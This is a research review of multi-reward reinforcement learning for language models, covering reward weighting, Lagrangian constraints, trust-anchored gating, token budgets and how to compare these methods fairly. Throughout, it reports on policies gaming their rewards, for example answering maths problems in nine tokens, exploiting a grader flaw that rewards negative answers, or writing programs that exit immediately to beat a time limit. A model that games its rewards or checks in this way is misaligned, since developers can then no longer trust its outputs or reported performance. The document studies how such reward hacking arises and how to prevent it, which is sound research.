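None of these rules uses a separate measure of quality, so none can detect that a reward has passed its proxy point. In the earlier Gaussian example, training changed the average reward but not its spread, so standardization would give that reward the same influence before and after its proxy point. SAW would lower the reward's weight as its average rose, but at the same rate whether quality was rising or falling. Gradient-based weighting could make the problem worse. Two rewards that both favour long answers have gradients that point in similar directions, so each raises the other's weight.

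Most of the experiments could not reveal this problem. In mathematics, the main reward checks the answer against a known solution, so it stays close to actual quality. In He and colleagues' summarization test, the same model with the same instructions produced both the rewards and the final scores. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in MO-GRPO, which gives every reward equal influence even if some reward models are less reliable than others.

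*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. It trained a model for Alibaba's Qwen App to suggest further edits after a user creates an image. The main reward predicted which suggestions users would click, and others covered format, length, diversity and similarity to the starting model's text. None of these rewards measured whether an edit made sense for the image. For example, the model might suggest removing a hat that isn't there or making a red hat red.

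The team added components one at a time and checked for such mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reinforcement learning.

| Training | Edits that don't fit the image | Repetitive suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| Click, format, length and similarity rewards | 4.4% | 28.1% |
| Diversity reward added | 4.0% | 19.1% |
| Separate standardization and changing weights added | 3.7% | 11.9% |
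| Reward for fitting the image added | 0.9% | 8.8% |

One of the rewards measured repetition, and standardization and changing weights greatly reduced it. They had little effect on edits that didn't fit the image, which no reward measured. The test is indirect because only the length and diversity weights changed, each according to a target, while the click reward's weight stayed fixed.

A trial with millions of users showed that clicks had become a poor guide to usefulness. Before reinforcement learning, the model raised the click rate by 25.3% and the rate at which users kept the edited image by 13.7%, compared with the app's previous system. After training with the five rewards and adaptive weights, the gain in clicks grew to 33.5%, but the gain in kept images shrank to 7.5%. Adding the reward for fitting the image raised the gain in kept images to 16.3% and left the gain in clicks almost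 unchanged at 32.7%.

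## Why can an easy reward crowd out a hard one?

Adding rewards together can produce a bad policy even when each one measures something the developer wants. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its responses under 200 tokens. One problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A policy trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. A policy trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote only "Answer: 1". Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and the policy had learned the easy reward at the expense of the hard one.

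### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues explain this with a small model of training on one prompt. It has two binary rewards, a primary one for correctness and an auxiliary one for brevity. The policy chooses among three kinds of response: a useless one that earns nothing, an easy one that always earns the auxiliary reward, and a hard one that may or may not earn the primary reward.

| Outcome | Easy response | Hard response |
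|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Auxiliary reward only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance that one response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a hard response succeeds when it doesn't earn both. Suppose the composite reward pays m for either reward alone, h for both and 0 for neither, as an equal-weight sum does with m = 1 and h = 2. The expected rewards are

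easy: ηh + (1 − η)m

hard: ηh + (1 − η)ρm

and the easy response leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)m

This difference is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. Even if η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so that hard responses usually succeed, the summed reward is 1.10 for an easy response and 1.01 for a hard one.

The easy response therefore maximizes the composite reward, and a good optimizer should find it. The paper proves that GRPO does so from any starting policy, if each update equals its expected value. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so easy responses have a higher expected advantage than hard ones whatever else is in the group. Hard responses can still become more common at first if the policy samples them more often than easy ones. In one calculation that started with 45% hard responses, 5% easy ones and 50% useless ones, hard responses became more common while there were still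 useless ones that scored lower. Then their occasional failures made them less common, and easy responses reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Whether this is a failure depends on how much the developer values each reward. A developer who values both equally should prefer the easy response. If the developer values the primary reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary one at 0.1, the easy response in this example is worth 0.19 and the hard one 0.83.

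The formula also suggests the damage should be small when η is close to 1, because one response can then serve both goals. This may be why Liu and colleagues saw accuracy on AIME fall by only a few points with a 4,000-token limit, which leaves room for a lot of reasoning. Only 1% to 2% of the Qwen models' responses met the 200-token limit before training.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward less weight. In the model, a hard response has the higher expected reward as long as the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the weight. If no response in a group is correct, the only possible rewards are 0 and the auxiliary weight. When K of the n responses earn the auxiliary reward, each of them gets an advantage of

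√( (n − K) / K )

which doesn't depend on the weight. One short response among eight wrong ones gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the weight is 1 or 0.001.

Such groups are common when problems are hard. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 4.9% of the test problems per attempt. If every problem had that success rate, 67% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. Since problems vary in difficulty, the true share would be higher.

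Li and colleagues calculated the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, at which the model still settles on hard responses. For the table, they assumed that no response can earn both rewards.

| ρ | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting with mostly hard responses | GRPO, starting with mostly easy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
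| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | None |

GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight when the primary task is fairly easy than when it is hard. When ρ was 0.2 or less, even a weight of 0.001 failed from both starting points. A training set usually includes some problems this hard, so no single weight is safe for the whole set.

Skipping the division would let a small weight stay small. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division, but only with equal weights, where their model predicts failure anyway. A small auxiliary weight might have worked better.

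### Tests on mathematics

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with at most 512 tokens per response and no KL penalty. The metric was pass@4, the share of test problems that a policy solves at least once in four attempts. A second setting imitated a flaw in an automatic grader by giving the auxiliary reward for a negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

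| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Brevity: correct and short | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal-weight sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% | 4.1% | 100.0% |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% | 61.6% | 4.1% |
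| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% | 4.0% | 91.9% |
| PG-OT | 20.3% | 9 | 19.4% | 4.0% | 100.0% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.2% | 9 | 19.6% | 3.9% | 100.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% | 2.1% | 100.0% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% | 63.2% | 4.1% |

Trust-anchored gating, the paper's own method, gives the auxiliary reward only for correct answers. With the brevity reward, it was the only method that avoided collapse. Compared with training on correctness alone, it cut response length by 44% but lowered pass@4 by about five points. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were similar, with 48.1% for correctness alone, 13.8% for the equal-weight sum and 45.3% for gating.

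The starting model is a poor baseline because its responses averaged 497 tokens, and the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer. A policy that writes nine tokens can therefore beat it. A model trained on correctness alone is the fairer comparison.

Taking the lower of the two rewards failed because, although it gives zero for a short wrong answer, it also gives zero for a correct answer of 300 tokens. A quick guess that is right a fifth of the time can therefore get a higher average reward than careful work. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues designed to stop one reward from dominating, gives the two rewards equal influence but no order of priority. The version of PG-OT in this test left out the GPT-4o inspections that removed misleading rewards in the original, so its collapse is weak evidence about the full method.

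Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight worked in only one of four cases, Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward. On Qwen3-1.7B, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, and smaller weights only delayed this. The larger model may have avoided this because it learned the mathematics better, which left fewer groups without a correct answer. Randomly dropping the auxiliary reward for half of the groups, as in Rubric Dropout, also worked only in that case.

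A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not stop the equal-weight sum from collapsing, and with a coefficient of 1 the policy learned almost nothing. The team tried no values in between, so a moderate penalty could still work.

### Other models and computer programs

The negative-answer reward caused the same collapse on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's pass@4 was 92.6% with correctness alone, 7.5% with the equal-weight sum, 8.9% with the Lagrangian version and 93.6% with gating.

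The brevity results on Llama were more mixed. Some policies learned to reason within the 128-token limit. The Lagrangian version solved more than 60% of problems per attempt on both models. Gating solved 65.7% with the smaller model and 62.7% with the larger one, so any lead over the Lagrangian version was small. Training on correctness alone reached 76.6% on both.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the team compared only three rewards. In the brevity experiment, accuracy per attempt was 70.8% with correctness alone, 57.9% with the equal-weight sum and 66.3% with gating. In the negative-answer experiment, accuracy with the sum kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%, so a developer who stopped training earlier would have missed the problem.

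The programming experiments rewarded programs for passing every test and for running quickly. The time limit was 60 milliseconds in one setting, which some correct programs can meet, and 3 milliseconds in the other, which no correct program met. The reported results are pass@4.

| Training reward | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
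| Correctness only | 32.5% | 32.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Equal-weight sum | 9.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 35.5% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

With the 3-millisecond limit, policies trained on the sum wrote programs that exited immediately. With the 60-millisecond limit, gating made the 4-billion-parameter model's programs about 11% faster on average than correctness-only training did, without lowering pass@4. The test set had only 185 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. The team did not test unequal weights or the Lagrangian version on programs.

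### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Trust-anchored gating chooses one reward as the anchor and computes

R = R_anchor · ( 1 + Σₖ λₖ Rₖ ) / ( 1 + Σₖ λₖ )

where the sums run over the auxiliary rewards and λₖ sets the size of each bonus. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Hard responses now have the higher expected reward, by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ), and the paper proves that GRPO settles on them for any positive λ, provided that η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and nothing pushes the policy toward short guesses.

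The bonus size mattered little in practice. As λ increased from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy per attempt stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%. Liu and colleagues had already used the gate. Their correctness reward and conditioned length reward add up to 0, 1 or 2, which GRPO treats the same as 0, 0.5 and 1.

A gate can still punish correct answers for being long. Let p be the share of correct answers in a group and s the share of those that are short. With λ = 1, the group's average reward is p(1 + s)/2, so a long correct answer falls below average when

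p(1 + s) > 1

If half of the correct answers are short, this happens once more than two thirds of the group is correct. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports the same problem at the same pass rate in a 10-billion-parameter model trained with a length reward. In Li and colleagues' gated run on Qwen3-4B, about three quarters of the correct answers ended up short, which lowers the threshold to 57% and may account for some of the lost accuracy. A smaller λ helps because it raises the reward for a long correct answer. *DRPO* (2025) shows that a graded length penalty has the same flaw. In its example, three of six answers are correct, and the penalty changes the advantage of the longest correct one from 1 to −0.17.

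The gate also failed to limit brevity to correct answers. About 37% of the gated Qwen3-4B policy's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. Those responses received no reward, but the same parameters produce all responses, so learning to shorten correct ones probably shortened wrong ones too.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to *Multi-Reward Hacking* or a replication of it. Other teams have tested similar gates, with mostly favourable results. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate and more concise when only correct answers could earn the length reward.

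*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a gate may not be enough. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus that grew steadily as correct answers got shorter. In one run, responses became 59% shorter and accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 88.8% to 84.4%. In a second run with a different random seed, accuracy collapsed to 59.6%. All three runs that added a length term for wrong answers also collapsed, even with a weight of only 0.01. It is unclear what those three runs tested, because the printed formula penalizes short wrong answers while the paper's analysis assumes a penalty on long ones. Lee and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail length limits are immune to this kind of collapse, but Li and colleagues' results contradict that, because their 200-token limit was pass-or-fail.

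The search agent in *What Broke & Why* offers evidence from rewards that a developer had chosen for practical use. With a plain sum, its training score reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers on test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The remedy was a gradual gate,

R = F + F · σ(F) · (all other rewards and penalties)

where F measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The factor F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. In a later comparison, a version without the gate survived but did worse than the gated one. Training on F alone collapsed, with the agent making far too many searches. Auxiliary rewards can therefore also support the primary one, at least in this agent.

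### Choosing the anchor

Trust-anchored gating can pick the anchor without being told which reward is primary. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measures how far each copy has moved. The reward whose copy has moved least becomes the anchor. The measure is the KL divergence per token, averaged over the trained copy's own responses:

drift = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) / average number of tokens

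The idea is that exploiting a reward often requires responses that the starting model would almost never give, such as the same guess to every problem. Those responses make the logarithm large. Averaging over the starting model's responses instead would miss them. On Qwen3-4B, that version of the measure gave brevity a lower drift than correctness (0.15 against 0.68) and would have led to the wrong anchor. Li and colleagues' version identified correctness as the anchor in all eight combinations of model and task. The auxiliary copies moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the correctness copies.

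In the three-response model, the drift after full training is −log π₀ of the winning response. If the starting policy gives easy responses 5% of the time and hard ones 45%, the drifts are 3.0 and 0.8. The rule therefore picks whichever behaviour was more common at the start, which could be a shortcut that the starting model already takes often. A reward that the policy never earns is also a risk, because it produces no updates and so no drift. The rule would make that reward the anchor, and the gate would then block every other reward.

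Most developers already know which reward is primary and can skip this step. An imperfect anchor is a harder problem. In these experiments, the anchor was always a check against known answers or tests. If it were a reward model for helpfulness, the gate would do nothing to stop the policy from overoptimizing it. The method also cannot handle two equally important primary rewards.

### How fair was the Lagrangian test?

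The Lagrangian version in these experiments was an adaptation of Moskovitz and colleagues' method. It trained the policy with GRPO on

R_P + νR_A

and updated the multiplier ν by dual ascent after each batch, starting from 0.5 with a step size of 0.05. The constraint required at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. For brevity this was a reasonable target, since 70.5% of the gated Qwen3-4B policy's responses were short. For negative answers it was a harmful one. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so any policy that met the constraint would get at least 45% of them wrong.

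Once the auxiliary rate passed one half, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps. The rest of the run trained on correctness alone, but the Qwen policies never recovered. With the brevity reward, the final Qwen3-4B policy solved 20.6% of problems per attempt and 22.2% in four attempts, so it must have given almost the same answers every time. Most groups then had no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from, and few if any contained a longer solution to reinforce. Removing the auxiliary reward could not change this because that reward had become constant, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that a constant reward cancels out of GRPO's advantages.

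Moskovitz and colleagues' methods differed from Li and colleagues' version in ways that could have prevented the collapse. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO made closeness to the starting model the objective, which would have kept pulling the policy back toward longer responses. Li and colleagues' version had no KL term. Its multiplier also could not go below zero, so it could remove the reward for short responses but not penalize them. The equality constraints in ξ-PPO allow negative weights, as would an upper limit on the share of short responses, but Li and colleagues tested neither.

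A negative weight would have to be applied while the policy still gave some long responses. Once all the responses in a group are short, they receive the same penalty, which standardization cancels. A negative weight could also make training unstable. In a group with no correct answers, standardization removes the multiplier's size but not its sign, so changing it from 0.01 to −0.01 would turn a full-strength push toward short responses into an equally strong push toward long ones.

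The experiments also did not test a minimum level of correctness, the constraint closest to what a developer would want. The policy would be trained for brevity, and a multiplier would raise the weight on correctness whenever accuracy fell below the minimum. With ordinary GRPO this might still fail, since extra weight on correctness has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues' final method, ACOER, comes close to such a constraint by giving a brevity bonus only for correct answers and shrinking the bonus when accuracy drops. On the same mathematics test, it cut response length by 62% with accuracy comparable to the starting model's. But ACOER also has a gate, so we can't tell from this result whether a minimum on correctness would be enough without one.

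## Do constraints beat well-tuned fixed weights?

Learned multipliers did better than fixed weights in Moskovitz and colleagues' dialogue task, but on the Qwen models in *Multi-Reward Hacking* they collapsed about as badly as an equal-weight sum. According to duality theory, the right fixed weights lead to the same optimal policy as the thresholds when there is a KL penalty. A large gap between the two methods therefore suggests either a practical advantage, such as finding good weights in fewer runs, or an unequal comparison.

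### What a fair comparison needs

The constrained and fixed-weight methods should get the same number of tuning runs, counting the runs used to find the constraint thresholds. Suppose the two methods are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points higher on average than a single run, so tuning one method ten times and the other once will make the first look better when it isn't. Running several seeds per setting shows how large this variation is.

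The evaluation score should be independent of the training rewards, because otherwise the method that exploits those rewards most will look best. Constrained and fixed-weight training should also use the same KL penalty and be compared at more than one training length, since fixed weights that work well in a short run may fail in a long one.

A comparison should also cover the whole trade-off. If one method trains a policy that is 80% accurate with 1,000 tokens per answer and another trains one that is 78% accurate with 600, neither is clearly better. Running each method at several settings shows how its accuracy changes with answer length. If the first method reaches only 75% accuracy at 600 tokens, the second is better at that length.

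### A constraint on a learned reward

Moskovitz and colleagues used simple text metrics as rewards. Dai and colleagues tested the same kind of constraint on a reward model in their 2025 paper on behavior-supported regularization. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model stood in for true quality. The team trained three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on 30,000 examples that the gold model had labelled.

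To find the proxy point, they trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty and noted where the gold score began to fall. They repeated this several times and chose the most conservative point. They then ran ξ-PPO, which holds the reward at its threshold and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model.

Dai and colleagues changed how the method limits its multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues had kept each multiplier between −1 and 1 with the hyperbolic tangent, but that function is nearly flat close to its limits. Its slope is 1 at zero but only 0.07 at an input of 2, where the multiplier is already 0.96. Dai and colleagues used large batches and so had few training steps, and their multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. They replaced the hyperbolic tangent with clipping, which lets a multiplier at its limit start to fall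 at the next update.

The constraint kept the reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method tested. The formula for combining advantages may have contributed to this variation, because small changes in the multiplier µ near its upper limit greatly change the balance between the reward and the KL term. With one reward, the reward's weight relative to the KL term is µ/(1 − µ), which is 4 when µ is 0.8, 9 when µ is 0.9, and infinite when µ is 1.

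The paper's own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), achieved the highest gold score with all three reward models. It trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict which tokens are likely in the reward model's training data. If the policy picks a token with a predicted probability below 0.0001, BSPO gives that choice a very low value. This steers the policy away from responses that the reward model can't score reliably. In one run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the responses contained only likely tokens, and on 58% when they contained unlikely ones.

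Dai and colleagues claim no advantage for the constraint over an ordinary KL penalty. They argue that both confine the policy to a region around the starting model, which only partly overlaps with the region where the reward model is accurate. Duality is another reason to expect similar results. With a single reward, a constraint can avoid a search for the KL coefficient, but in theory it can't beat the best coefficient. The test is also weak evidence about composite rewards, where the balance between components matters.

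### LACONIC: a token budget

The length of a response is much easier to measure than its quality. *LACONIC* maximizes correctness while limiting the average response to a budget of B tokens. For a response of length L, the reward is

R = r − λ · max( 0, (L − B)/B )

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch with average length L̄, the multiplier changes to

λ ← λ + η( L̄/B − 1 ), kept between 0 and Λ

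The penalty applies only to responses over the budget, while the multiplier depends on the average over all responses. Once the average is below the budget, the multiplier falls, and when it reaches zero, the policy trains on correctness alone.

The ceiling Λ keeps length from outweighing correctness. With a budget B of 1,500 tokens, a maximum length L_max of 4,000 and a ceiling of 0.3, the longest correct answer earns a reward of at least 0.5, while a short wrong one earns 0. The paper derives a limit for the ceiling, B/(L_max − B), which is 0.6 here. At that value, the longest correct answer could earn as little as a short wrong one.

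Using (L − B)/B without the floor at zero rewarded responses for being shorter than the budget required. When the team trained a small mathematics model this way, its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and its responses shrank to fewer than ten tokens. Unlike the Qwen policies in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, this model later recovered, and it finished with nearly the same test accuracy as the version with the floor.

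The main experiments trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, with a budget of 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests. The fixed penalty is an earlier method called Efficient-Reasoning, and ThinkPrune shortens the reasoning in stages.

| Training | DeepScaleR: accuracy | DeepScaleR: tokens | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: tokens |
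|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC was more accurate than the fixed penalty and used fewer tokens. On Qwen3-8B, a budget of 1,000 tokens cut response length by 46% compared with GRPO, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.2%.

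A more direct test used LACONIC's training setup but replaced the changing multiplier with a constant. The runs used DeepScaleR with a 1,000-token budget.

| Weight on length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Learned multiplier | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The learned multiplier beat weights of 0.001 and 0.01 on both measures. It was 5.5 points more accurate than a weight of 0.05 but used 115 more tokens. The accuracy gap was also 5.5 points on MATH, one of the four tests, where the two policies' answers were almost the same length (1,049 and 1,018 tokens). A fixed weight keeps penalizing long answers after the average length has fallen, which may explain some of this gap.

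The size of the gap is uncertain. The two largest weights differ by a factor of five, and the best one may lie between them. Four runs with different step sizes and ceilings, at a budget of 1,500, differed by only 0.7 points, which suggests results are fairly stable. But a weight of 0.001 lowered accuracy on MATH by 2.6 points and made the answers longer, which a length penalty shouldn't do. Variation between runs may therefore be larger than those four suggest.

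### A stronger fixed weight

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a multiplier with a better-tuned baseline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, with rewards for format, the task and length. The length reward was at its maximum up to 1,596 tokens, then fell steadily to zero at 4,096. The best fixed weights they found were 1 for format, 2 for the task and 1 for length. The multiplier version kept the format and task weights and adjusted only the length weight, using almost the same update as LACONIC. Every result is an average of three seeds.

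The fixed weights were more accurate on eight of nine measures and tied on the other, while the multiplier's answers were 12% to 40% shorter. The team also tried several fixed settings on one test, which asks when an event happens in a short video. In the table, an answer counts as correct if its time span overlaps the true one for at least half of the total time the two spans cover.

| Weights for format, task and length | Correct | Tokens |
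|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| 1, 2, learned multiplier | 40.2% | 556 |
| Recalculated for each prompt | 43.4% | 579 |

With the task weight at 2, a straight line between the results for length weights of 1 and 4 passes through about 38.8% at 556 tokens. The multiplier was 1.4 points above that line, and 3.5 and 3.0 points above it with looser and stricter overlap requirements, respectively. The standard deviation across seeds, where reported, is at most 0.4 points. At this length, the multiplier therefore seems to offer a better trade-off than the fixed weights tested, although a length weight of 2 or 3 could also lie above the line.

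The last row is the paper's own method, GRAB. For each prompt, it chooses non-negative weights α that add up to 1 and minimize

αᵀ C α

where C contains the correlations between the rewards across the responses to that prompt. A reward that duplicates others tends to lose weight, and one that conflicts with them tends to gain it. With only two varying rewards, the weights are always equal.

The team tuned the multiplier's target so that its answers were about as long as GRAB's, and GRAB was more accurate on all nine measures. They argue that one length weight can't suit every prompt, because a policy can safely shorten some answers but not others. But GRAB's weights varied little between prompts. When all three rewards varied, the length weight averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.07. It is surprising that such small differences would help so much.

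### The comparisons side by side

The table adds studies from earlier sections. Dashes mark missing information.

| Study | Policy | Components | Fixed weights tried | Judge of quality | Seeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | GPT-2 | Word overlap, intent | Chosen from 10 runs | Six text metrics | 5 (3 in long runs) | Multipliers better |
| Safe RLHF | 7B | Helpfulness, harm | 7 | GPT-4 | — | Multiplier better |
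| Pandit and colleagues | — | Helpfulness, harm | Several, from 3 to 30 | People | — | Fixed penalty better |
| Ramirez and colleagues | A classifier | Accuracy, rate of one class | 20 | Accuracy at the target rate | — | Multiplier better |
| *Leash* | Two small reasoning models | Correctness, length | 1 | Known answers | — | Multiplier converged faster |
| Dai and colleagues | 7B | One reward model, KL divergence | Several KL coefficients | 8B gold model | — | No advantage claimed |
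| *LACONIC* | 1.5B | Correctness, length | 3, plus zero | Known answers | — | Multiplier better |
| Li and colleagues, video questions | 4B | Format, task, length | 4 on one test | Known answers | 3 | Fixed weights more accurate, multiplier shorter |
| Li and colleagues, *Multi-Reward Hacking* | 1.7B and 4B | Correctness, plus brevity or negative answers | 2 (5 in one setting) | Known answers | — | Both usually collapsed, but a fixed weight worked in one case |

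None of these comparisons meets every criterion. The comparison by Moskovitz and colleagues comes closest, with equal tuning runs, several seeds and two lengths of training. But the methods they compared differed in how strongly they pulled the policy back toward the starting model, and half of the evaluation score measured word overlap, as one of the rewards did.

### Where do the gains come from?

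Weak baselines probably explain some of the cases where constraints beat fixed weights. Multipliers did best where the fixed weights tested were far apart, as in Safe RLHF and LACONIC. Even in Ramirez and colleagues' set of 20 weights, which spanned six orders of magnitude, neighboring weights differed by a factor of about two. In the video experiments, the multiplier produced shorter but somewhat less accurate answers than the tuned weights did.

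Thresholds alone don't explain the gains. All-PPO and PPO-SAT, two of Moskovitz and colleagues' methods, used the same thresholds as the successful methods but did worse. A bad threshold can also do more harm than a roughly chosen weight. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues' constraint on negative answers ruined Qwen3-4B's accuracy, while a small fixed weight on those answers did not.

Weights that change during training may help, but they aren't always necessary. Huang and colleagues computed their multipliers beforehand and kept them constant, and their models were safer than an early Safe RLHF model at any level of helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty also beat a changing multiplier, although that penalty may never have switched off.

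To separate the two effects, a developer could record the multiplier at the end of a constrained run, then train a new policy with that value as a fixed weight. If the new policy did as well, the multiplier's only advantage would be finding the right weight. If it did worse, changing the weight during training would matter too. None of the language-model studies in the table reports this test. LACONIC's comparison with fixed weights comes closest, but those weights were round numbers, not values its multiplier had reached.

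Changing what a reward measures may also help more than changing its weight. In *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept a fixed weight on length but penalized unimportant text more heavily. During training, the model also splits its own reasoning into chunks and rates each chunk's importance from 1 to 5. The penalty multiplies each chunk's length by 5 minus its rating, so chunks rated 5 incur no penalty. Only correct answers earn any reward. Responses became 11% to 39% shorter, and accuracy rose. Chen, Feng and colleagues show that this reward corresponds to a limit on the weighted length, with the Lagrange multiplier held constant.

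### Do length budgets suit constraints better than quality scores?

A developer can count tokens exactly, but usually sets a threshold for a learned score by estimating its proxy point. Even with a good estimate, quality can change while the score stays at its threshold, as it did in Dai and colleagues' test.

LACONIC's token budget also directly controlled the trade-off between length and accuracy, with no other setting to retune. Lowering the budget for DeepScaleR from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens cut average test length from 2,462 to 1,643 tokens and accuracy from 50.3% to 47.1%.

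Those lengths are above the budgets because the test problems were different and the policy could write longer answers than in training. The spread was wider in the video experiments, where average length ranged from 556 to 4,489 tokens across the tests, with a training target of 2,500. A developer can correct for this by counting tokens on new prompts and adjusting the budget, but adjusting a learned score's threshold after a similar change of prompts would require new measurements of quality.

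A harm limit falls between these cases. In Safe RLHF, zero has a clear meaning because it marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses, but a model still has to estimate which side a response is on.

However, measuring a constraint exactly doesn't protect the other rewards. The 200-token limit in *Multi-Reward Hacking* was easy to check, but the Qwen policies met it by guessing the answer in nine tokens.
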